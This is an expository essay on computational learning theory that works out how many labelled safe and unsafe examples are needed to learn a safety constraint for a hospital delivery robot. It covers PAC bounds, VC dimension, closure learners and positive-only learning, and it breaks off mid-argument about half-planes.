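# How many labelled examples it takes to learn or refine a safety constraint

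## What is being learned and what the guarantee says

A safety constraint is a rule, or a set of rules, that separates situations where a machine may act from those where it must not. Engineers often write these rules by hand, but an algorithm can also infer them from situations that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The algorithm returns a set of permitted situations that extends beyond the labelled examples. Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how many labelled examples this takes. The field goes back largely to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which defined what it means for a program to learn a concept from examples with a stated reliability. This definition is now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, and the number of examples needed to meet it is the sample complexity.

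### A delivery robot, in two versions

A hospital wants a constraint for a robot that carries medicines and linen between wards. The robot records its speed, its load, the slope of the floor and the distance to the nearest person. Each combination of these readings is a case, which a constraint either permits or forbids. The safe set is the set of all cases that satisfy every true constraint. The learner receives only labelled cases from inside and outside the safe set.

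In Version A, a case is safe when each of its four readings falls inside its own interval, so the safe set is a box. Suppose the true intervals are 0 to 1.2 metres per second, 0 to 40 kilograms, −4 to 4 degrees, and 0.8 to 10 metres (the range of the sensor). The learner knows the shape is a box and has to find the eight end points. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, use the same shape in two dimensions. Their concept is a man of "medium build", who weighs 150 to 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner has to recover those limits from a list of men with yes-or-no labels.

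In Version B, which has no geometry, a committee has drafted 200 candidate rules, such as "no hot liquids in an occupied lift", and an unknown subset of them is in force. Each case must now include enough detail to show which of the 200 rules it breaks. A constraint set is a collection of rules, and it permits a case only if the case breaks none of them. The committee's draft therefore allows 2²⁰⁰ different constraint sets, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and the learner has to pick one. Kearns, Li and colleagues treat a problem of the same form in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, where a learner must tell lions from other animals using a conjunction of attributes from a longer list, such as "is a mammal and is large and has claws and has four legs". In the committee's problem, attributes such as "obeys rule 17" replace ones such as "has claws".

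### Why one error rate is too few

A learned constraint set can permit an unsafe case (a false permission) or refuse a safe one (a false refusal). A false permission can injure a patient, while a false refusal leaves a tray of medicines standing in a corridor, which is also bad but usually less serious.

The usual definition of error adds the two together. Blumer and colleagues measure error as the probability that the learned set and the true set disagree on a randomly drawn case. Written out, that is

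error = (share of cases that are unsafe) × (fraction of unsafe cases permitted) + (share of cases that are safe) × (fraction of safe cases refused).

The overall error rate weights the two kinds of error by how often each class occurs, and, as *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) points out, a user's priorities may be quite different. Suppose one case in 200 on the hospital's floors is unsafe. A constraint set that permits everything then has an error of 0.5%, well within a tolerance of 1%, although it stops no unsafe cases. Another constraint set, which refuses every unsafe case and 1% of the safe ones, has an error of just under 1%, so it looks about twice as bad by the overall rate.

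The hospital could fix this by tightening the overall tolerance, but to be sure that at most 1% of unsafe cases get through, it would need an overall error of at most 0.005%, which is 200 times stricter than the 1% it started with.

Medical data show the same pattern. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) compares classifiers on a dataset about neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, over 1,000 random splits. Three standard methods missed diseased cases, the more serious error, at average rates of 31%, 53% and 60%. A method designed to limit that error reduced it to 3.8% but mislabelled 76% of the other class. A hospital that asks only for few false permissions should expect something similar, because a robot that never moves would meet that requirement.

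Valiant's original definition treated the two kinds of error separately. His learned rule never accepts a negative example but may reject a small fraction of the positive ones. He also sketched a two-sided variant with a second probability distribution for the negative examples. Kearns and colleagues adopt that variant. Their learner can choose to draw a positive or a negative example, each kind has its own distribution, and the error on each must stay below the tolerance. Keeping the errors separate, as these definitions do, is better for a safety constraint. Later theory more often uses a single rate, so a reader who sees "1% error" in a safety claim should check which examples the 1% is measured over.

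### Probably approximately correct

Let D be the distribution of cases, meaning how often the robot meets each combination of readings. Nobody needs to know D. Someone draws m cases from it, each independently of the others, and labels them correctly. The learner returns a constraint set h. The PAC guarantee is

Pr over samples of size m [ error of h on D ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the error of h is the probability that h misjudges one new case drawn from D. The error tolerance ε is the largest error rate the guarantee allows. The failure probability δ is the chance that the sample was so unrepresentative that the guarantee does not hold. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the hospital could imagine repeating the entire exercise, fresh sample and all, a great many times. At least 95% of the repetitions would end with a constraint set that misjudges at most one case in a hundred.

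Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why both parameters are unavoidable. Some ε has to remain because ruling out every rare corner case could require seeing nearly every possible case, and some δ has to remain because any random sample can be unlucky. Kearns and colleagues illustrate both with their lions. Rare midget lions may exist but be missing from the sample. The learner then wrongly keeps "is large" in its definition, but this causes few errors because midget lions will seldom turn up later either. Or every lion in the sample may happen to walk on two legs, in which case the learner keeps that attribute too and goes wrong on most lions it meets. In the hospital example, the equivalent of this second accident would be a sample in which every case happened to come from the one ward with no ramps.

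The definition allows the sample size m to depend on ε, δ and the safe sets that the learner considers possible beforehand, but the same m has to work for every distribution D and every one of those safe sets. This m is a worst-case number, so a particular hospital may need fewer examples.

In return, the definition requires random, independent draws. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, explains that the draws must be random because an adversary could otherwise choose only examples that fail to separate right hypotheses from wrong ones, and then no number of examples would help. A supplier who submits only easy cases causes the same problem, even without malice. Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. A robot that logs ten readings a second on a five-minute trip produces 3,000 cases,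 but nearly all of them are close copies of their neighbours, so the hospital cannot count them as 3,000 independent draws.

The guarantee limits the average error over D but doesn't cover any particular case. With an error of 1%, the mistakes could all occur in one place, such as the ramp outside the dialysis unit, and the robot would then be wrong there every time. ε also counts all errors equally, regardless of harm, so a brush against a linen trolley counts as much as a fall on the stairs.

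The guarantee also applies only to the distribution D. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Kearns and colleagues remark that "has claws" alone might be enough to pick out the lions among circus animals. That rule could fully meet its guarantee at the circus and be nearly worthless outside it. Such a change between the examples and the place of use is called distribution shift.

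### The hypothesis class

The hypothesis class is the collection of constraint sets that the learner considers possible before seeing any examples. In Version A it contains every box in four measurements, and in Version B the 2²⁰⁰ subsets of the committee's list.

A learner without such a restriction can fit its examples perfectly and still fail on new cases. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) shows this with a rule that memorises its examples. In the robot's case, the rule would permit exactly the safe cases in the sample and refuse all others. It would make no mistakes on the sample, but because the readings are continuous, a new case would practically never repeat an old one, and the robot would not move. In the book's example, where half of all cases are positive, the memorising rule has an error of one half however large the sample.

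A problem is realizable when the true safe set belongs to the hypothesis class and the labels are correct. This assumption could easily fail for the robot. A loaded robot needs more room to stop, so the safe speed probably falls as the load rises, and the safe set would then have a slanted side that no box can match. In Version B, the committee may have forgotten a rule, in which case no number of examples will remove the false permissions that only that rule would have caught.

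When the problem is not realizable, the guarantee weakens to what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call agnostic PAC learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned set's error exceeds that of the best member of the class by at most ε. If the best possible box misjudges 3% of cases, a tolerance of 1% allows the learned box to misjudge up to 4%.

The measurements may also leave out something that matters. If the robot does not record whether the floor is wet, two cases with identical readings can have different true labels, and no rule based on the readings gets both right. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, study how this affects the two errors. When safe and unsafe cases overlap heavily and every case must be labelled, it may be impossible to keep both errors within their limits, even for someone who knows both distributions exactly. Their procedure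 therefore leaves some cases undecided. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that both errors are within the limit among the cases it does decide. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend, with a 25% limit. A classifier that had to label everyone, with a limit on only one error, typically kept that error under 25% but left the other well above it. In the hospital, the robot would stop and call a porter when it could not decide, and the hospital would want to know how often that happens.

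### VC dimension

A larger class requires more examples, so the theory needs a measure of class size. Counting works for Version B but not for Version A, which has infinitely many boxes. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, works for both. It is the size of the largest group of cases that the class can label in every possible way, or "shatter", as learning theorists call it.

If the class is intervals of permitted speed, its VC dimension is exactly 2. Intervals can label two cases, at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, in all four possible ways. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 permits only the slower case, 0.9 to 1.1 only the faster, 0.4 to 1.1 both, and 0.6 to 0.9 neither. The dimension is therefore at least 2. It cannot be higher because, given any three speeds, no interval can permit the slowest and the fastest while refusing the one between.

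Boxes in four measurements have dimension 8. It is at least 8 because there are eight cases that boxes can label in every possible way. Each is a variant of one ordinary case in the middle of the range, made by raising or lowering one of the four readings (speed, load, slope or distance). To permit any chosen set of variants, we start with a small box around the ordinary case and extend only the sides that face those variants. Each side faces exactly one variant, so every one of the 2⁸ = 256 labellings has a box.

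No group of nine cases can be labelled in every possible way by a box. Suppose we mark one case with the lowest speed and one with the highest, then do the same for the other three measurements. This marks at most eight cases, so at least one is left unmarked. Each of its readings lies between those of two marked cases, so any box that permits all the marked cases permits it too. No box can therefore label that case unsafe and all the others safe. Blumer and colleagues prove the general result, that the limit is 2n for boxes in n measurements. *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a textbook chapter, stresses that the lower bound needs only one well-chosen group of eight, while the upper bound requires a proof that covers every group of nine.

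Prior knowledge lowers the dimension. If the hospital knew in advance that each measurement needs only one limit (a maximum for speed, load and slope, and a minimum for distance), the same marking argument would use four marks instead of eight, and the dimension would be 4.

The VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of members, since shattering d cases takes 2^d different constraint sets. Version B therefore has dimension at most 200. It reaches 200 if, for every rule, some case breaks that rule and no other, because those 200 cases can then receive any labels, depending on which rules are in force. The dimension is lower when rules overlap. For example, it would be 1 if the committee had drafted 200 speed limits that differed only in the maximum speed.

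Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain why learning depends on the VC dimension. If a class shatters a group of cases and the learner sees labels for half of them, those labels give no information about the other half, because every combination of the remaining labels is still possible. A class that shatters groups of every size, such as the class of all conceivable safe sets for the robot, has infinite VC dimension, and no sample size gives a PAC guarantee for it.

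To estimate how many examples it needs, the hospital must first establish which labels it can get. Logs of uneventful trips supply only safe cases, and a cautious learner would then return the closure, the smallest permitted set consistent with them. The hospital must also specify which of the two errors the tolerance applies to, and as a fraction of which cases. The estimate also depends on whether the class is a box of dimension 8 or a list of rules that may reach 200, whether two nurses would give the same case the same label, and whether the robot will work in the corridors where the examples came from or in the new wing.

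## How many examples are needed when both safe and unsafe cases are labelled

Suppose the hospital's staff draw cases at random from the robot's logs, a nurse labels each one safe or unsafe, and the learner returns a constraint set that agrees with every label. Learning theorists call such a learner consistent. Many constraint sets usually agree with the same examples, and a bound for consistent learners holds no matter which one the learner returns.

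### Counting constraint sets

Version B is easier because the committee's 200 candidate rules allow only finitely many constraint sets. Blumer and colleagues and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* both derive the number of examples needed from the chance that a bad constraint set agrees with every labelled example.

A constraint set is bad if its error exceeds ε, meaning that it contradicts the nurse's label on a random case with probability greater than ε. A bad set therefore matches the label on one example with probability at most 1 − ε and, because the examples are drawn independently, on all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With a tolerance ε of 1% and 500 examples, any given bad set has at most a 0.7% chance of matching every label.

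That would settle the matter if the hospital had a single constraint set in mind from the start. But the learner chooses after seeing the examples, so it might return any bad set that survives. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the hypothesis class H has |H| members, the chance that some bad one survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring that to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives

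m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the committee's list, ln|H| is 200 × ln 2, or 138.63, and ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 14,163 examples.

The number of examples needed depends much more on the error tolerance than on the other two inputs. Adding one more candidate rule doubles the number of constraint sets but requires only 69 more examples. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% requires 391 more. Tightening the error tolerance from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of examples by ten.

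Although the formula grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, it still gives an impractically large number of examples when the learner considers every rule. The textbook works out a problem with 30 yes-or-no attributes, an error tolerance of 5% and a failure probability of 1%. If the learner considers only conjunctions of attributes, 752 examples are enough. If it considers every possible way of labelling the cases, the formula gives about 14.9 billion examples, although only about 1.07 billion different cases exist.

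### From counting to dimension

Version A has infinitely many boxes, so the sum above is infinite. Building on Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Blumer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the different ways boxes can label a finite group of cases.

Suppose a bad box has agreed with all m examples, and imagine a second sample of m fresh cases. The box misjudges more than εm of these on average, and with probability at least one half it misjudges εm/2 or more. So if bad boxes often agreed with the whole real sample, some box would often make at least εm/2 mistakes across the two samples, all of them in the second. That would be a strange coincidence, because all 2m cases come from the same distribution. We can therefore pair them off and let a coin flip decide which member of each pair goes into which sample. For any one pattern of at least εm/2 mistakes, the chance that all of them land in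 the second sample is at most 2^(−εm/2).

It remains to count the patterns. Sauer's lemma, a standard result in combinatorics, implies that a class of VC dimension d can label 2m cases in at most (2em/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the two numbers, doubling the product to allow for the "one half" above, and setting the result to δ gives

m ≥ (2/ε) × (d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

Since m appears on both sides, the hospital has to solve for it by trial and error. Boxes in four measurements have dimension 8, which gives an answer of about 23,400 examples. Two samples of that size can together be labelled in 2^46,800 ways, and boxes can produce at most about 4 × 10³³ of those labellings.

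Blumer and colleagues also give a formula that needs no trial and error, the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε), which comes to 66,204 examples for the box. Their argument for boxes alone needs only 4,061. The general bound found by trial and error is nearly six times that, because it has to hold for every class of dimension 8.

The dimension formula gives about 556,000 examples for the 200 rules, almost 40 times the 14,163 found by counting. Counting gives the lower number here because the dimension is as high as the size of the class allows. The dimension formula gives a lower number when a class has many members but a low dimension, as in Blumer and colleagues' example of rules that add up weighted yes-or-no attributes and compare the total with a threshold. With n attributes, the number of examples grows as n² by counting but only as n by the dimension formula.

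### How few could ever be enough

These numbers are sufficient, but a better learner might need fewer examples. Blumer and colleagues show one limit on how few, using two constraint sets that disagree about a single case that occurs with probability ε. A learner cannot tell the sets apart until that case appears in the sample. If ε is 1%, there is more than a 5% chance that a sample of fewer than 297 examples will not include it.

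A second limit depends on the dimension. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, prove that no learner can guarantee the result with fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. For the 200 rules this is 622. Their proof constructs a distribution that makes learning hard. Take 200 cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Let one of them make up 92% of everything the robot meets, and let the other 199 share the remaining 8% equally. Of 622 examples, only about 50 will be rare cases, so at least half of the rare cases almost certainly stay unseen. The sample contains no information about their labels. Averaged over all the possible truths, any learner gets half of the unseen ones wrong, which makes its average error at least a quarter of 8%, or 2%. The error can never exceed 8%, and a quantity with that ceiling and an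 average of 2% must exceed 1% more than one time in seven. (Ehrenfeucht and colleagues state the theorem for a failure probability of at most 1%, but with 200 rules the same steps also cover 5%.)

Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the constant by a factor of 8/3, which raises the proven minimum from 622 examples to about 1,660. The 14,163 examples from simple counting are therefore less than nine times the minimum, and both numbers grow in proportion to the length of the committee's list. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues similarly note that, for conjunctions in general, any consistent learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

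Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find a constraint set that fits them in a reasonable time. Suppose the hospital permits a case if it meets every condition on any one of three lists, each drawn from n attributes. The number of examples needed grows only as n, but Ehrenfeucht and colleagues report that finding three lists that fit is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. The best fast method they knew of searches a larger class and needs a number of examples that grows as n³, which is eight million when n is 200.

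### No free lunch

No sample size gives a PAC guarantee for a class of infinite VC dimension, and the "no free lunch" theorem shows how badly a learner can do on such a class. In the version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the learner gets m examples from 2m possible cases, and any labelling of the cases might be the true one. For any learner, there is a labelling and a distribution that give an error of at least 10% with a probability of at least 10%. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, explains why by averaging over the labellings. At least half of the cases remain unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected error is at least a quarter. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a formal version of the theorem that a computer can check line by line.

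*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) connects this with Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the next raven to be black. On this reading, a finite VC dimension makes the inference possible. The hospital has to restrict the set of rules it considers, and it cannot learn from the examples which restriction to use.

If the true safe set has slanted sides, the hospital might want to loosen the restriction from boxes to any region with flat sides and no dents. The class of such regions has infinite dimension, because for any number of cases arranged on a sphere, a region with enough sides can separate any subset from the rest. Blumer and colleagues show that this class is still learnable if the number of examples may grow with the number of sides of the true region. The hospital then can't know in advance how many examples it needs,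 unless someone can say how many sides to expect.

### Removing the extra logarithm

The dimension bound for consistent learners is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, while the lower bounds are of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. For decades nobody knew whether any learner could match the lower bounds.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that every consistent learner has a guaranteed error that falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labelled examples, exactly when the "star number" of the class of rules is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of cases for which, starting from some rule in the class, switching to another rule can flip the verdict on any one case without changing the others. Rules that set a maximum speed have star number 2, because a small change in the limit can flip the fastest permitted case or the slowest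 forbidden one, but no other case flips alone. Rules that permit only the cases inside a box have an infinite star number. If a box permits none of the cases on a list, however long, switching to a tiny box around any one of them permits that case alone. When the star number is infinite, some consistent learners do worse, and the best guarantee that covers them all falls only as (log m)/m.

Voting removes the logarithm. The simplest scheme splits the sample into three equal parts, fits a consistent box to each, and permits a case if at least two of the boxes permit it. The vote is wrong only when at least two boxes are wrong about the same case, which seldom happens when the boxes are fitted to independent samples. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, June 2026) proves that this scheme achieves the optimal order for any class of finite dimension.

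Two earlier methods use more complicated votes. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, was the first to reach the optimal order, using overlapping subsamples that a recursive procedure selects. With 23,400 examples, this method would fit about 2,900 boxes. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, then showed that bagging, an ordinary technique from the 1990s, also reaches the optimal order. Bagging draws random subsamples with replacement, fits a constraint set to each and takes a majority vote. By Larsen's theorem, 248 subsamples would be enough here.

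None of this reduces the number of examples the hospital can put in its plan, because the constants in the proofs are so large. Hanneke proves that a sample of (1,800/ε)(d + ln(18/δ)) is sufficient, and he says the constants are large. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's constant is ten million.

| Bound, at 1% error and 5% failure probability | Box (d = 8) | 200 rules (d = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest that any learner could need in the worst case | at least 297 | at least 1,660 |
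| Counting constraint sets | does not apply | 14,163 |
| Dimension bound, any consistent learner | 23,400 | 556,000 |
| Hanneke's vote | 2.5 million | 37 million |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's vote of three | 11 billion | 203 billion |

For a class of high dimension, Hanneke's proven count drops below the ordinary bound only when the tolerance is smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁷. The vote probably needs far fewer examples than the proof requires, and the optimal order is still useful for judging how the number of examples scales. But the theory ignores whether a hospital can inspect the result. A safety officer can read and dispute a single box, which is eight numbers. The region where two of three boxes agree need not be a box, and a vote of 248 is much harder to inspect.

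### Bounds that use the sample itself

The hospital can calculate all of these counts before labelling anything, because they depend only on the class and the two tolerances. But the counts must be large enough for the worst distribution. Rademacher and margin bounds depend on the collected cases, so they can be tighter when those cases are easy.

To find the Rademacher complexity of a class, take the m cases in the sample, discard their labels and toss a coin for each one. Then look for the constraint set that matches the tosses best, and record its matches minus its mismatches, divided by m. The average of this score over all possible tosses is the complexity. It is 1 for a class that can fit any noise whatever and 0 for a class with a single member. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the class satisfies

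true error ≤ error on the sample + Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Suppose the hospital's 14,163 cases break only 12 of the 200 rules. Constraint sets that differ only in the other 188 rules agree on every case in the sample, so the sets can produce at most 2¹², or 4,096, different patterns of verdicts. The complexity is at most √(2 ln N/m), where N is the number of patterns. This limit falls from 14% for the full list to 3.4% because most of the committee's rules hardly matter on these floors.

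At a tolerance of 1%, though, the Rademacher bound doesn't help this hospital. Its last term alone stays above 1% until the sample reaches about 166,000 cases, because that term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, whereas the bounds above shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m. More refined versions, which cover only the constraint sets with few errors on the sample, shrink at the faster rate. Rademacher bounds are more useful for very large classes, where a count or a dimension gives no usable bound, and for problems in which no member of the class is perfect.

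Margin bounds apply when the learner computes a score and permits a case if the score is above zero. The margin of a correctly judged case is its distance from the boundary between permitted and forbidden cases. Suppose the robot gets a camera, and software summarises each picture as 1,000 numbers. The rules that divide these summaries with a flat boundary form a class of VC dimension 1,001. If all the summaries lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and some flat boundary divides the examples correctly with a margin of at least 0.1, then roughly (1/0.1)² = 100 replaces the 1,001 in the bound, which no longer depends on how many numbers describe each picture. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues generalise this kind of result in *Scale-sensitive dimensions, uniform convergence, and learnability*, using a version of the VC dimension for functions that return scores.

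A vote also has a margin, which is the share of voters who are right minus the share who are wrong. A margin of 1/3 means that two-thirds are right. Larsen's proof for bagging depends on showing that small margins are rare.

With a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the substitute for the dimension would be 2,500, which is worse than the original 1,001. Safety limits often have a gap too small to help. The robot drives at every speed up to and beyond 1.2 metres per second, so its logs will contain safe cases just below the limit and unsafe ones just above it, with no gap between them. A picture of an empty corridor and a picture of a person lying on the floor are more likely to be far apart. In either case, the hospital learns the size of the gap only after labelling, so it can't use the gap to decide in advance how many examples to label.

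### When unsafe cases are rare

So far ε has been the error rate over all cases. To keep false permissions below 1% of unsafe cases, a hospital must set ε to 1% times the share of cases that are unsafe. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, ε must be 0.00001. The 200 rules then need about 14.2 million random cases, a thousand times as many as at ε = 0.01. At ten seconds a label, one nurse would need about twenty years of full-time work to label them.

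Only about 14,160 of those 14.2 million cases would be unsafe. Nearly all the rest are routine trips, which the nurse labels only to find the unsafe ones. If the hospital could draw unsafe cases directly, it could repeat the counting argument on them alone. A constraint set that permits more than 1% of unsafe cases has a probability of at most 0.99^m of forbidding all m cases drawn. Summing this bound over 2²⁰⁰ constraint sets gives 14,163 again, this time counting only unsafe examples.

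The learner needs safe examples too, because a constraint set that refuses everything is consistent with any number of unsafe ones. If the hospital wants both error rates below 1% and divides the 5% failure probability equally between them, it needs 14,232 cases of each kind. The nurse would need about 79 hours to label all 28,464. This two-distribution arrangement, used by Valiant and by Kearns and colleagues, avoids labelling millions of routine trips, but it doesn't make the underlying problem easier. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that their lower bound still holds in this arrangement after minor changes to the proof.

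It also assumes that the unsafe examples are independent draws from the unsafe cases the robot would really encounter, in their natural proportions, which is hard to achieve. The obvious way to get such examples is to wait for them to occur. If the robot makes 200 trips a day and the hospital takes one case from each trip, to keep the draws independent, collecting 14,163 unsafe cases would take about 194 years. A hundred hospitals with similar corridors could collect them in about two years by pooling their logs.

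Someone must also find the unsafe cases in the logs without labelling every trip. An automatic filter could flag trips with hard braking, but it would miss the hot soup in an occupied lift, and the guarantee would cover only dangers that make a robot brake hard. Incident reports are similarly biased towards cases in which somebody was hurt.

The hospital could also stage unsafe cases, which is quick, but the 1% would then apply only to the mix of cases the testers thought of. Suppose wet floors account for 20% of the robot's real unsafe cases and 0.5% of the staged ones. A constraint set could permit every wet-floor case and still pass at 1% on the staged cases, while permitting at least a fifth of the real unsafe cases. Staging more cases in the same proportions would not fix this.

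Many hospitals would have no unsafe examples to label. A robot that has run for a year without an incident leaves a long log of safe trips, and its owners may be unwilling to stage a collision with a patient to get an unsafe example.

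## Learning constraints from safe examples alone

A log of safe trips is enough to learn some constraints, and for those the guarantee against false permissions is stronger than any in the previous section. But when every label is "safe", a constraint set that permits everything agrees with all of them, so the learner has to return the most cautious set that fits the examples.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as learning from examples drawn independently from the safe cases, in the proportions in which they occur, with error measured on all cases, safe and unsafe. The paper traces the idea to Valiant, who remarked in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but that we may prefer not to do so for non-elephants. Similarly, the hospital's safe trips have natural proportions,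 while its unsafe cases include everything from a wet floor to an open lift shaft.

### The closure, for boxes and for rules

In Version A, the learner finds the lowest and highest value of each reading among the safe examples and returns the box defined by those ranges. If the fastest safe example was at 1.17 metres per second, the robot may not go faster, even though the true limit is 1.2. At most eight examples determine the box's eight end points, so a safety officer can look up and check them.

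In Version B, the learner starts with all 200 candidate rules in force and removes every rule that a safe example breaks. For example, one safe trip with hot soup in an occupied lift permanently removes the rule "no hot liquids in an occupied lift". The remaining rules are the strictest set from the committee's list that still permits every example.

Both procedures return the closure, which is the intersection of all sets in the class that contain every safe example. If the true safe set belongs to the class, it is one of these sets, so the closure lies inside it and permits no unsafe case. When the procedure learns rules, a safe example never causes it to remove a true rule, because safe cases break no true rules.

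This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds even for a sample of one case or a sample from a single ward. Sample size affects only false refusals, so in this section ε is the share of safe cases that the learned constraints refuse.

### Counting safe examples

For the box, mark off a strip just inside each of the eight sides of the true box, wide enough to hold one eighth of ε of the safe cases. If every strip contains at least one example, the learned box reaches into every strip, and any safe case it refuses must lie in one of them. The strips together hold at most ε, so the box refuses at most that share. All m examples miss a given strip with probability at most (1 − ε/8)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm/8). Summing over the sides gives, for a box in n measurements,

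m ≥ (2n/ε) × ln(2n/δ).

With n = 4, this is 800 × ln 160, or 4,061 examples. The number is the same as with both kinds of label, because Blumer and colleagues don't use the unsafe examples in their argument for boxes. At 200 trips a day, the robot collects that many safe cases in about three weeks.

For the 200 rules, the counting argument from the previous section applies to safe cases alone, so 14,163 safe cases are enough, or about ten weeks of trips. If the hospital chooses the closure instead of just any consistent collection, it no longer needs a similar number of unsafe cases, and its rate of false permissions falls from at most 1% to zero.

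The average result is better than this bound suggests. Suppose a safe case breaks some false rule with probability p. The rule remains after m examples with probability (1 − p)^m, so on average it causes a share p(1 − p)^m of false refusals. This share is small when p is large, because the examples soon eliminate the rule, and when p is tiny, because the rule rarely causes a refusal. It is never more than about 1/(2.718m). For 200 rules, the average share of false refusals is therefore at most 1% after about 7,360 examples.

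### Why the closure needs no extra logarithm

Boxes and rule collections are both intersection-closed, meaning the overlap of two members is also a member. The overlap of two boxes is a box, and combining two rule collections gives a collection that permits exactly the cases both permit. For these classes, the closure always belongs to the class.

Hanneke proves that, for any intersection-closed class of VC dimension d, the closure's error is at most

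(21d + 16 ln(3/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. This matches the order of the lower bounds without any voting. Auer and Ortner had come within a factor of ln d and left the rest as an open problem. Darnstädt solved it in 2015, and Hanneke's version has constants about 15 times smaller when d is large.

The proof relies on the fact that another safe example can only enlarge the closure, so the region of false refusals can only shrink. Suppose that, after half of the sample, this region holds a share K × d/m of the safe cases. About Kd/2 of the remaining examples will fall inside it. These are independent draws from the region, so the ordinary dimension bound applies there and leaves a fraction of order (ln K)/K of the region's safe cases still refused. The final region therefore holds a share of order (ln K) × d/m of all safe cases. This reduces a large K to roughly ln K, and an induction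 over sample sizes keeps K below a fixed constant.

Hanneke's general formula gives 23,351 examples for the box and about 426,600 for the 200 rules, so the hospital should use the smaller, specific counts above. For boxes, the formula gives a lower number than the strip argument only above about 33 million measurements. It is more useful for intersection-closed classes that have no convenient sides or rules to count.

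### Which classes can be learned this way

When a class is not intersection-closed, the closure may fall outside it. An improper learner can still return the closure because it may return any set, but a proper learner must return a member of the class.

Gereb-Graus showed in 1989 that an improper learner can learn a class from safe examples alone if and only if the class of its finite intersections has finite VC dimension. Natarajan had started work on the subject in 1987 with a stricter model that allows no false permissions, and characterised the classes that a proper learner can learn in it. Shvaytser (1990) and Kivinen (1995) then characterised the classes that improper learners can learn in that model and bounded the number of examples needed.

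Intersections are awkward to work with, but an equivalent quantity, the one-centred star number, is defined using only the class itself. It is the size of the largest group of cases in which, for each case, some member of the class refuses that case and permits all the others. Hanneke introduced the number in 2024, and *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) describes it.

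We can show that the two are equal by starting with such a group, where each case has a set that refuses it and permits the others. Intersecting these sets for any choice of cases gives a set that refuses exactly those cases, so intersections can label the group in every possible way. Conversely, if intersections can label a group in every possible way, then for each case some intersection refuses it alone. At least one set in that intersection must refuse the case, and that set permits all the others because the intersection does.

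The one-centred star number always starts from a set that permits everything, unlike the ordinary star number, which Hanneke and Yang introduced in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014). For boxes in four measurements, the ordinary star number is infinite but the one-centred one is 8, by the same argument from extreme readings that limits the boxes' VC dimension. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) credits Hanneke with showing that the one-centred star number determines the optimal sample size for improper learners.

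### A sloping limit of unknown slope

The hospital might want the speed limit to fall as the load rises, with a constraint that permits every combination of speed and load on one side of a sloping line. This region is called a half-plane. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, and the dimension bound for learning one from both safe and unsafe examples is about 9,500 examples. No number of safe examples is enough to learn a half-plane without unsafe ones.

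Suppose the safe cases all lie on a circle, in suitable units of speed and load. The intersection of all half-planes that contain the sample is its convex hull, the polygon whose corners are the outermost examples. Here every example is a corner, and the polygon's edges run inside the circle. A new safe case on the circle will almost certainly miss every corner and fall outside the polygon, so the closure excludes it, and the false refusal rate stays at 100% even after a million examples.

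A less cautious learner, which also accepts cases that lie between the examples, fails too. Suppose there are N cases on the circle, with N far larger than the sample. A random half of them are the ordinary trips, which occur equally often and together make up half of what the robot meets. The other half is a single unsafe case x, picked at random from the remaining cases. A line can separate x from every other case on the circle, all of which are safe, so this is a valid half-plane problem.

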